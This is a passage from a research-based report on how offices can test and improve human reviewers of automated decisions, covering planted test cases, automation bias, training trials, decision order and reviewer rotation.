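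Reviewers, like screeners, may recognise planted cases by unrealistic details. A fictional applicant might have no earlier correspondence, or a payslip might have the wrong typeface. Building planted cases from closed real ones helps. The office can also show a mixture of planted and ordinary cases to a few people who know the work and ask them to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, the planted cases need more work. Reviewers may also talk to each other, so if an office sends the same back-pay case to all twenty reviewers in one week, some may catch the error only because a colleague mentioned it.

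#### Protecting applicants

Planted cases must not affect real people. If the applicant is fictional, the software has to block the payment, the letter and any entry in a register. The office must also keep the case out of its statistics and any data it uses to retrain the system. Attaching a wrong output to a live application is riskier, because a real person may be wrongly refused if nobody intercepts the decision. An office that does this anyway should copy the airports and have someone decide the case afresh, with the planted error removed.

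Even fictional cases make real applicants wait longer. At 18 minutes each, 20 planted cases take up six hours of a reviewer's month.

#### Telling the reviewers

Testing staff without warning requires only a little deception. The office can tell reviewers that the programme exists without revealing which cases are planted or when they will arrive. The airport screeners knew that projected images were used to monitor their performance. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, told participants in a laboratory study about the planted cases in advance because a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists.

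Telling reviewers beforehand that some cases will be planted also matters because monitoring can make them less inclined to question an algorithm openly, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns. Reviewers who first learn about planted cases in a disciplinary meeting have good reason to keep later doubts about the algorithm to themselves.

For each planted case, the office records the decision, the reviewer's reasons and the time taken. The reasons matter because a reviewer might grant the subsidy out of sympathy without noticing the back pay. The office then tells the reviewer that the case was planted and what the error was.

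Airports give this feedback at once, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing was projected. Reviewers could similarly come to believe that every error is a test. An office can reduce this risk by also telling reviewers about real errors that they or their colleagues corrected.

### What twenty planted cases can show

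If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The reviewer may miss anywhere from about one in seven such errors to about half.

One round of 20 cases therefore can't rank reviewers finely. If all twenty reviewers in the example office had a true detection rate of exactly 70%, the best would typically score 17 or 18 and the worst about 10, purely by chance. A manager who praised the top scorer and retrained the bottom one would be responding to that chance variation.

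Scoring an individual reliably takes more cases than comparing groups. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of airport screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

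A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, converts the reliability of one test into that of a longer or shorter one. If r is the original reliability and the new test is k times as long, the new reliability is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 20 planted cases instead of 100, k is 0.2 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32. If reviewers differ from one another as much as the screeners did, about a third of the variation in their scores would be real and the rest would be luck. At 20 cases a month, an office would need five months to reach 100 cases per reviewer and almost eleven to reach 214.

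Easy cases make individual scores even less informative. At the airport, the average screener detected over 90% of projected images towards the end of the study, so screeners' scores could differ little. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 had doubled, from 93 to 189. An office should replace planted cases that nearly everyone catches.

Results for a whole office are much more precise than those for one reviewer. If twenty reviewers receive 20 planted errors each and catch 280 of the 400, the interval for the catch rate is about 65% to 74%. Similarly, in the Claude Code test described earlier, which planted one command per session, the overall refusal rate is accurate to within about two percentage points, but the results show almost nothing about any individual tester.

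### Why the test can overstate ordinary detection

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on this. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, as if screening baggage, and the conditions differed only in how often a tool was present.

| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed |
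|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Later laboratory studies found even higher miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one, and that radiologists searching for rare targets miss up to 30%. Chen and Howe's review concludes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

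When targets are rare, people typically stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report one. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that they usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. In signal detection terms, their response criterion has moved towards acceptance. The effect persisted when experimenters made participants wait before answering, which is another reason to doubt that a compulsory minimum review time would make reviewers catch more errors.

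The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy. All of these studies involve searching images. A reviewer reading a file has a list of documents to check, so may be less likely to stop early than someone scanning a cluttered picture.

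Still, planting errors makes errors more common, which could change the behaviour the office is trying to measure. A reviewer in the example office handles 500 cases a month, of which 10 have wrong outputs. If the office adds 20 planted errors, 30 of 520 outputs are wrong, and the share of errors rises from 2% to about 5.8%. To keep it at 2%, the office would also have to add 980 cases with correct outputs, which is impractical. If reviewers respond to rarity as the volunteers did, they will do better during the test than in an ordinary month.

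*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this concern is justified. Students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. In one block of 250 searches, 10% contained a T. Another block had the same kind of searches plus 50 planted ones that always contained a T, which raised the overall share to 25%. The students found more of the ordinary targets when the planted ones were present, and false alarms remained rare. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68% to about 76%. A final experiment suggested that the improvement came mainly from targets seeming more common, and not from the feedback alone.

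This helps an office that wants its reviewers to catch more errors, while the planting continues. But the measured detection rate is probably too high for an auditor who wants to know how reviewers perform without planted cases. The experiment can't show how much too high, because its participants were students searching for letters, and its targets were five times as common from the start as errors are in the example office.

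Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. They compared planting cases with having two people read every image. Planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, a far larger increase than any office would consider. Participants detected more targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with targets from those without. The experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial observers in each.

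In the example office, where right outputs far outnumber wrong ones, even a small rise in false overrides could outweigh the extra detections.

An office can reduce the distortion by planting fewer cases. With two per reviewer each month, the share of wrong outputs rises only to about 2.4%. The office would collect 240 results in six months, and if reviewers caught 168 of them, the interval for the office-wide catch rate would be about 64% to 75%. But each reviewer would have only 12 results, which is too few for individual scores.

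### Errors nobody thought to plant

Planted cases measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error planted. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, the students found more ordinary targets of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a follow-up showed that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that was planted more often.

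Reviewers could learn the same habit. If an office plants mostly back-pay errors, its reviewers may turn straight to the payslips and overlook a household member whom the system left out, while still scoring very well on the planted errors.

The rarest kinds of error are probably the hardest to catch. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An office's 2% error rate may similarly consist of a few common faults and dozens of kinds that a reviewer sees once a year.

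Successful appeals, audit findings and known software faults are good sources of new planted errors. The office should vary the kinds of error it plants and report a separate detection rate for each, so that a high score on common errors doesn't hide a low score on unusual ones. But it can't plant a kind of error that nobody has noticed. To find those, someone has to decide ordinary cases without first seeing the system's answer.

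### Deciding the same case blind

In a blind second decision, another official judges the case from the file alone, as a case auditor does before scoring a review. This method does not depend on invented errors, so it can reveal kinds of error that the office did not know about.

The second official has to be independent of the system as well as of the first reviewer. The EDPS paper describes a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's decision, so neither can follow the other. But if both can see the system's output, both may follow it, and their agreement then provides little reassurance.

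When a blind second decision differs from the original, either one could be wrong. Suppose the officials making the second decisions are right 95% of the time and decide 1,000 random cases again. The table shows the expected results for the two versions of the example office from the section on override rates, one where reviewers detected 80% of errors and one where they detected 10%.

| | Reviewers detect 80% of errors | Reviewers detect 10% of errors |
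|---|---|---|
| Wrong final decisions in the sample | 14 | 42 |
| Disagreements where the first decision was wrong | 13 | 40 |
| Disagreements where the second decision was wrong | 49 | 48 |
| Total disagreements | 62 | 88 |

In the better office, nearly four in five disagreements are the second official's mistakes. This happens because the second official has 986 right decisions to get wrong and only 14 wrong ones to put right. An office that treated every disagreement as a reviewer's error would conclude that 6.2% of its decisions were wrong, when the true figure is 1.4%. (Some disagreements may also have no wrong side, if the rules leave room for judgement.)

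Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements. The EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaker process and records of how often reviewers disagree. Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses a similar process, in which two radiologists view each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. In an audit, the third person should see both decisions without knowing which was the original, and should look for evidence that settles the case instead of voting for the more plausible answer.

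Once the third person has settled the disagreements, the office knows which system outputs in the sample were wrong and can calculate what share of them the first reviewers corrected. That share would be close to 80% in one version of the office and 10% in the other. But a thousand random cases contain only about 20 wrong outputs, and at 18 minutes per case the second decisions alone take 300 hours, compared with six hours for 20 planted errors.

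The method also misses errors that both people make. If two people each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors escape both. The share is often higher because the same errors are hard for everyone to catch. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which, if one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Both officials will also be wrong if the file lacks the decisive document.

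Blind decisions can also help interpret a high agreement rate. An external audit cited in the EDPS paper found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Suppose other officers assessed a sample of these cases without seeing the algorithm's result. If they chose the same risk level as VioGén 94% of the time, the original officers' 95% agreement would be unremarkable. If they chose it only 70% of the time, seeing the result must have changed many of the original officers' assessments. That would not prove inattention, because the officers may have been right to change their minds.

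### Reviewers working without the system

The same reviewer can also decide some cases without any system output. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests doing this regularly, and the EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of operators' decision-making without automated support. These exercises test whether the reviewer can still do the job unaided, rather than whether a particular outcome was right, as a blind second decision does. A reviewer who can't decide a case alone is unlikely to recognise a wrong output, even when paying attention.

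The office learns most from decisions made without the system's output when it compares them with decisions on the same cases with a wrong output attached. Suppose it prepares ten cases with known answers and gives all ten to each of its twenty reviewers. For each case, a random half of the reviewers see a wrong output and the other half see none. This produces 100 decisions of each kind.

If reviewers decide 90 of 100 cases correctly without an output and 60 of 100 with a wrong one, the wrong output lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points. They had the knowledge and evidence to decide correctly but deferred to the output, or stopped looking once they had seen it. If they decide 60 correctly in both conditions, the errors have another cause. The reviewers may not know the rules well enough, or the file may be too confusing, and telling them to be more sceptical of the system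 would not help.

The office should use closed or fictional cases to test how reviewers decide without the system's output. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and an unaided official in 5%, withholding the output in live cases would expose some applicants to a greater risk of error. However, reviewers can tell that closed cases are an exercise and will probably try harder. The results then show how well reviewers can decide with and without the output, but unannounced planted cases better show how closely they look at cases day to day.

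## Does training help reviewers catch the system's errors?

The training a reviewer needs depends on why she misses errors. In the rent subsidy case, the reviewer overlooked the back pay and approved the wrongful refusal. If she didn't know that the scheme ignores one-off payments, a course on the rules would teach her that. If she knew the rule but assumed that the software had already removed such payments, she needs to learn how the system works and where it fails. If she knew both and still didn't open the payslips, her employer could warn her about automation bias. It could also give her practice cases in which the system is wrong, then show her what she missed.

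When a single course mixes subject knowledge, system knowledge, warnings and practice, nobody can tell which part worked. Researchers have tested some of the four more thoroughly than others. The most direct evidence favours practice on the system's failures, but it comes from a laboratory experiment with 23 engineering students.

### What the two guides ask for

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft's long list of possible training topics includes which inputs matter most to the algorithm, how its output changes when an input changes, which groups it flags more often, and how often it makes mistakes. The list also includes automation bias, algorithmic aversion and the danger of routine. Training should not present the algorithm as infallible or encourage reviewers to serve the organisation's interests, such as retaining customers. It should also assure reviewers that they can reject an output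 without suffering for it, whereas the Polish trainer told employment office staff the opposite.

The draft also cites an Austrian administrative court, which ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

The EDPS checklist has much of the same content. It calls for mandatory introductory training on what the system can and can't do and how it might fail, along with lessons on automation bias and ethical decision-making. It also calls for exercises built on known failures, which the Dutch training list lacks, though the Dutch draft suggests under monitoring that reviewers could receive feedback on their accuracy. According to the checklist, top management should also be trained in oversight.

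The checklist includes reconsidering oversight procedures whenever the organisation updates the system, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. If an update to the rent subsidy office's system fixed the back-pay fault, reviewers who had learned to look for back pay would keep searching for an error that no longer occurred, and might miss any new errors the update introduced.

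Neither guide backs its list with evidence that reviewers trained this way catch more errors.

### Subject knowledge and experience

Reviewers need some subject knowledge, because they can't recognise a decision that breaks rules they don't know. The benefit of additional knowledge is harder to estimate, because most of the evidence compares people who already differ in experience and may differ in other ways too.

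The mammogram experiment described earlier, by Dratsch and colleagues, included radiologists with three levels of experience. The AI system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
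|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the system's suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only on such cases would have found that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the cases wrong.

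A smaller simulation found a larger difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced residents had lower odds of automation bias than the junior residents (odds ratio 0.09). If half of the junior residents' answers had shown automation bias, about 8% of the advanced residents' answers would have. An effect this large from 20 people is likely to shrink in a bigger study, and according to the paper, the result needs confirmation in larger groups at several institutions.

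Experience doesn't always help reviewers catch errors. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. People who work with a reliable system for years learn their subject, but they also learn that the system is usually right.

For an office, this supports teaching reviewers the rules thoroughly, but it doesn't justify exempting senior staff from checks. It also doesn't show that a two-day course on the rules would give a new reviewer the protection that the very experienced radiologists had built up over years.

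### Knowing how the system works and fails

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

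Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set containing errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also lowered how often physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1% of cases.

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

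The trial is good evidence that a 20-hour course doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians given the flawed set might have scored 73% too, or they might have scored 60%. (The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, also lists 50 participants, six more than the preprint reports.)

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up trial, tested information given at the moment of decision. In the trial, 72 physicians, again all with AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three. Half of them also saw two cues: the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice in that case, based on the ratings of three other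 language models. The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

This is encouraging, but the traffic light is itself a system output. A physician who sees a red light might go back to the patient's symptoms, or might simply drop the diagnosis and so defer to three other models. The score would improve either way, so it doesn't show whether the physician examined the case. The trial also tested both cues together, so it doesn't show whether knowing the model's general accuracy, which a training course can teach, helped at all.

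I expect training to be more useful when it explains a specific fault than when it gives an error rate, though neither trial tested this. Reviewers who know that the system averages the last three payslips without removing back pay can check the payslips for back pay, whereas knowing that the system is wrong in 2% of cases gives them little idea where to look.

Universities are adding this material to their teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in an exercise. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of medical training is still limited.

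### Warnings about automation bias

Warning reviewers about automation bias is the cheapest kind of training, but it has had mixed results. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people performed a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong output) but not errors of omission (missing what the system didn't flag). Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second person who sees the same output is probably not a good substitute for training.

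Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and wrote that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This conflicts with Skitka's result less than it seems to, because a course that cuts errors of commission by a third is worth having even if it doesn't prevent the bias.

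The review also found that people check automation less when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. A reviewer may therefore gain little from a course if she still has to answer the phone between sign-offs. One sensible item on the EDPS checklist is that operators should have no other tasks while they oversee the system.

A warning may also lead reviewers to change more correct outputs, because it encourages suspicion without identifying which outputs deserve it.

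### Practice on the system's failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who only received a warning with people who also practised. The participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid was supposed to sound an alarm, diagnose the fault and propose a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings.

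The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. They then trained everyone for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two of the faults for the other. After each 20-minute unit, the researchers told the second group how well they had detected faults.

A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed on the same day. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

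| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and practised on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were very small. The percentages for the first missed alarm are consistent with eight of ten people in one group and two of eleven in the other, but a gap that wide is still unlikely to be due to chance.

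By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost disappeared, because the students who had only received a warning had improved. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two failures in training. So the practice mainly helped its group avoid the first mistake, which is still valuable where that mistake means somebody loses their rent subsidy.

Office reviewers may not learn from their mistakes in this way. A fault that nobody noticed in the simulator eventually pushed the cabin's readings far out of range, but a wrongly refused applicant may give up without the reviewer ever hearing about it. An office that relied on experience alone could wait years for the improvement that the students showed within an hour, so it has to tell reviewers about the errors they missed.

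The last row of the table matters most for sign-off, because a wrong diagnosis is closer to a wrong system output than a missed alarm is. Practice on missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The students who had practised looked at about a third more readings while no alarm was sounding, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did.

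Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the reverse. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look for faults more when the aid gave no alarm. Each group had learned to distrust only the function that had failed. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. In an office, reviewers would therefore practise on wrong refusals, wrong grants and, if their work includes unflagged cases, cases that the system should have flagged.

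Reviewers who check more evidence can still miss errors. The students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it, so checking matters. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They may have misread the evidence, or explained it away because the aid disagreed. Similarly, a course could get reviewers to open every payslip without helping them catch more errors, and it would still look successful in an access log.

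### Deciding before seeing the output

Instead of relying on training, some researchers would have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the system's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. A reviewer who has already written "grant" at least has to notice the conflict if the system proposes a refusal.

The best-known evidence for cognitive forcing comes from a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. Its 199 online participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. In the three forms of cognitive forcing tested, participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They relied less on wrong suggestions under cognitive forcing than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation, but they gave the worst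 ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

A newer experiment had less favourable results. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

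In the last block, every AI suggestion was wrong, so physicians could answer correctly only by overruling the AI. They caught about 58% of its errors. The rate was 52% among those who had decided first and 65% among those who saw the AI's answer first.

Neely gives no margin of error for these two figures. With only 48 physicians divided between the groups, a 13-point difference could be due to chance, so I would not conclude that deciding first does harm. The experiment also gives no sign that it helped.

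The physicians also did not readily recognise that the AI had failed. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that it had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Many must have overruled it repeatedly without concluding that it had got worse. An organisation that pooled its reviewers' decisions would have seen the override rate climb, and according to Neely, the researchers suggest monitoring at the organisational level.

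The study is limited because it tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

#### Why the results may differ

Deciding before seeing the AI's output can help only when that first decision is right. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. A physician misled by the mismatch would already have recorded a wrong answer before seeing the AI's output, so committing to it would not have helped. I think this is the most likely explanation, although the study did not test it.

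The comparisons also differ. Buçinca's favourable result combines three procedures, only one of which had people decide first, and her participants were choosing ingredients, a task that involved no professional judgement. The physicians had first worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time, which may have led them to keep trusting it after it failed.

A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), suggests that whether AI gives the first or second opinion makes little difference to average diagnostic performance. Either way, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. But average performance can improve even if people still follow the AI's wrong advice.

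#### What it could do in the example office

Suppose the reviewers in the example office decide all 10,000 cases before they see the system's output. They correctly decide 90% of the 200 cases where the system is wrong and 95% of the other 9,800. They then see the output and may change their decisions.

The reviewers initially reach the right answer in 180 of the 200 cases where the system is wrong. They keep 70% of those answers after seeing the output, so they correct 126 errors and miss 74. They also start with the wrong answer in 490 cases where the system is right. If they give up 90% of those answers after seeing the output, 49 false overrides remain. The office ends with 123 wrong decisions (74 + 49) instead of the system's 200.

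If reviewers give up only 70% of their false overrides, 147 remain, and the office ends with 221 wrong decisions. Reviewers who stick to their first answers can leave the office with more wrong decisions than it would have with no review. This risk is greatest where the system is more accurate than an unaided person, which is often why the organisation bought it.

Even if deciding first doesn't improve reviewers' decisions, it records their initial judgement, which a normal log lacks. The office needs that judgement to score reliance on good and bad advice separately. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft also suggests having reviewers decide several cases before the algorithm does and comparing the results, to test whether there is enough room for human judgement.

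If most applications deserve a grant, a reviewer can still cheat by entering "grant" every time and then switching to whatever the system proposes. Her first answers would reveal this, because their accuracy would be no higher than the share of applications that deserve a grant.

### How long the effects last

None of these experiments followed reviewers back to their ordinary work. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training, and Qazi's physicians had 75 minutes for their six cases. A reviewer in the example office sees about 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so what she learned about the system's failures has to last through many correct outputs.

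In the laboratory study *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed. They found that failures affected people more strongly than correct advice did. If the same is true in an office, an occasional reminder of a real error might offset many uneventful days. But working with an aid in a laboratory is a poor guide to six months at a desk, so the study is not a sound basis for setting the interval between refresher courses.

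The two experiments also do not show whether training makes people reject sound advice more often. Bahner and colleagues counted checks, missed faults and wrong repairs, but not how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. Qazi's trial reported overall scores and first-choice diagnoses, but not needless overrides.

### How to test a course

To find out whether its training works, an office needs to measure how often reviewers catch the system's errors and how often they override correct decisions, both before and after the training, and compare the results with those of reviewers who haven't taken it. Quiz results and satisfaction forms aren't enough, because a reviewer who can define automation bias may still approve a wrong refusal.

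The fairest way to form the groups is by lot. In the example office, ten of the twenty reviewers could take the course in March and the other ten in September. Each reviewer gets 20 planted errors before March and another 20 in the summer. Suppose these are the detection rates:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 60% | 78% | +18 points |
| Still waiting | 60% | 68% | +8 points |

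Reviewers who took the course improved by 18 points. Those in the waiting group, who hadn't taken it, improved by eight, perhaps because they knew someone was testing them or because trained colleagues had talked about the course. The best estimate of the course's effect is the difference, ten points.

With 200 results per group in each round, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the course may have had no effect. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many planted errors. That is more than one small office can manage, but several offices using the same system could run the test together.

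Planted errors may make reviewers more alert than usual, but both groups receive them, so much of that distortion cancels out in the comparison. Feedback is a bigger problem, because telling reviewers which planted errors they missed also trains them. That training might work quickly, as it seems to have done for the students who caught up after a single missed alarm. The office should withhold that feedback until the last round of the evaluation is over.

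#### Counting needless overrides

The false-override rate is easier to measure in live work than the detection rate, because false overrides occur only in cases that reviewers changed. The original example office has only 218 such cases a month, so a case auditor who doesn't know which reviewers took the course can check all 218.

This count can reverse the conclusion about whether a course helped. Suppose the training raises the detection rate from 60% to 70% across the whole office, so reviewers correct 20 more errors a month. If the false-override rate also rises from 1% to 2%, they wrongly change 98 more outputs a month.

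In signal detection terms, such a course has not made reviewers any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Their sensitivity was 0.25 + 2.33 = 2.58 before the course and 0.52 + 2.05 = 2.57 after it. The course only lowered their threshold for judging an output wrong, and a memo telling them to be more suspicious might have done the same for less money.

If every error counts equally, the extra 20 corrections are worthwhile only if false overrides rise by fewer than 20 a month, or about 0.2 percentage points. If the false override rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the change would be obvious within a month. But a rise of 0.2 points among ten trained reviewers would take about half a year to distinguish from chance, so the office should keep counting false overrides long after the course ends.

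#### Which errors to test, and when

The final test should include some kinds of error that the course did not cover. If reviewers improve only on the fault they practised, the course may still be justified when that fault is common, but the office shouldn't report the result as a general improvement in review.

A test in the week after the course will probably overstate its benefit. A second test three months later shows how much of the benefit has lasted, provided that the comparison group has still not been trained.

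An office can't always leave people untrained for that long. It may have a legal duty to train everyone who oversees the system, and even without that duty it would be wrong to let a reviewer who doesn't know the rules handle real applications. In that case, the office can give everyone the standard course and randomly choose who also gets an extra part, such as two hours of practice on wrong outputs with feedback. Comparing the two groups would also be more useful than testing whether training as a whole works, because the practice session is the part an office could most easily add to a course it already runs.

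## Does rotating reviewers keep them attentive?

Even a well-trained reviewer may stop looking for errors after months of mostly correct outputs. The EDPS checklist therefore recommends rotating operators across tasks "to avoid habituation", the tendency to stop noticing things that rarely change, but it cites no trial in support. None of the studies below tested rotation on reviewers of automated decisions. Their evidence comes from radar, airports, breast screening, factory inspections and bribery games.

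The word "rotation" covers three practices, which are meant to work in different ways:

- Changing tasks within a shift is meant to prevent tiredness and habituation. A reviewer might check benefit decisions for an hour and then answer letters for half an hour.
- Moving reviewers to another type of case or another system every few months is meant to break up routine.
- Changing who checks whose work is meant to stop people from becoming too friendly to criticise each other, or from colluding.

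An office can use one kind of rotation without the others. For example, a reviewer who changes tasks every hour may still have the same case auditor for ten years.

### Changing tasks within a shift

During the Second World War, radar operators became worse at detecting aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. To study the problem, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount this history but doubt that the decline occurs in every job that involves searching for something rare.

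Breaks can help people stay attentive. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the research since Mackworth, describes an early experiment in which people responded more slowly over a session of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption. Most later laboratory studies also found that breaks reduce the decline. These studies tested breaks, and switching to a different task may not be as restful.

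Airport rules reflect the same concern. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), screeners should normally look at X-ray images of bags for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes without images. The limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. An airport can give screeners other work during the ten minutes, such as searching bags by hand.

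The rule isn't evidence that 20 minutes is the right limit. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport screeners, some of whom worked the usual 20 minutes while others could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Both groups found the same share of projected images of weapons, within the margin of error, but the study was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Performance did decline over time when the workload was high. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes findings on how long people can work without a break as apparently contradictory, possibly because the jobs differ so much.

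In the example office, reviewers have about 18 minutes per case, so a 20-minute limit would mean a break after almost every file. Vigilance research is more relevant to people who sign off a rapid stream of similar items, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. Even then, the tasks differ because Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice each jump of the clock hand, whereas a payslip stays in the file for the reviewer to open.

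The EDPS checklist advises against combining oversight with other work, but reviewers can follow this advice and still change tasks if they finish one before starting the next. The checklist also recommends compulsory "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. These may be worthwhile for reviewers' wellbeing even if they don't raise the detection rate.

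### The breast-screening trial

The largest trial on this question took place in English breast screening, where two readers examine every woman's mammograms. If both readers work through a batch in the same order and their attention fades along the way, they will be least attentive for the same women. If one starts from the other end, the women one reader sees last are the ones the other sees first.

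*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres. For each batch, typically about 35 women, software randomly assigned the two readers to see the cases in the same order or in opposite orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
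| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Women about whom the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

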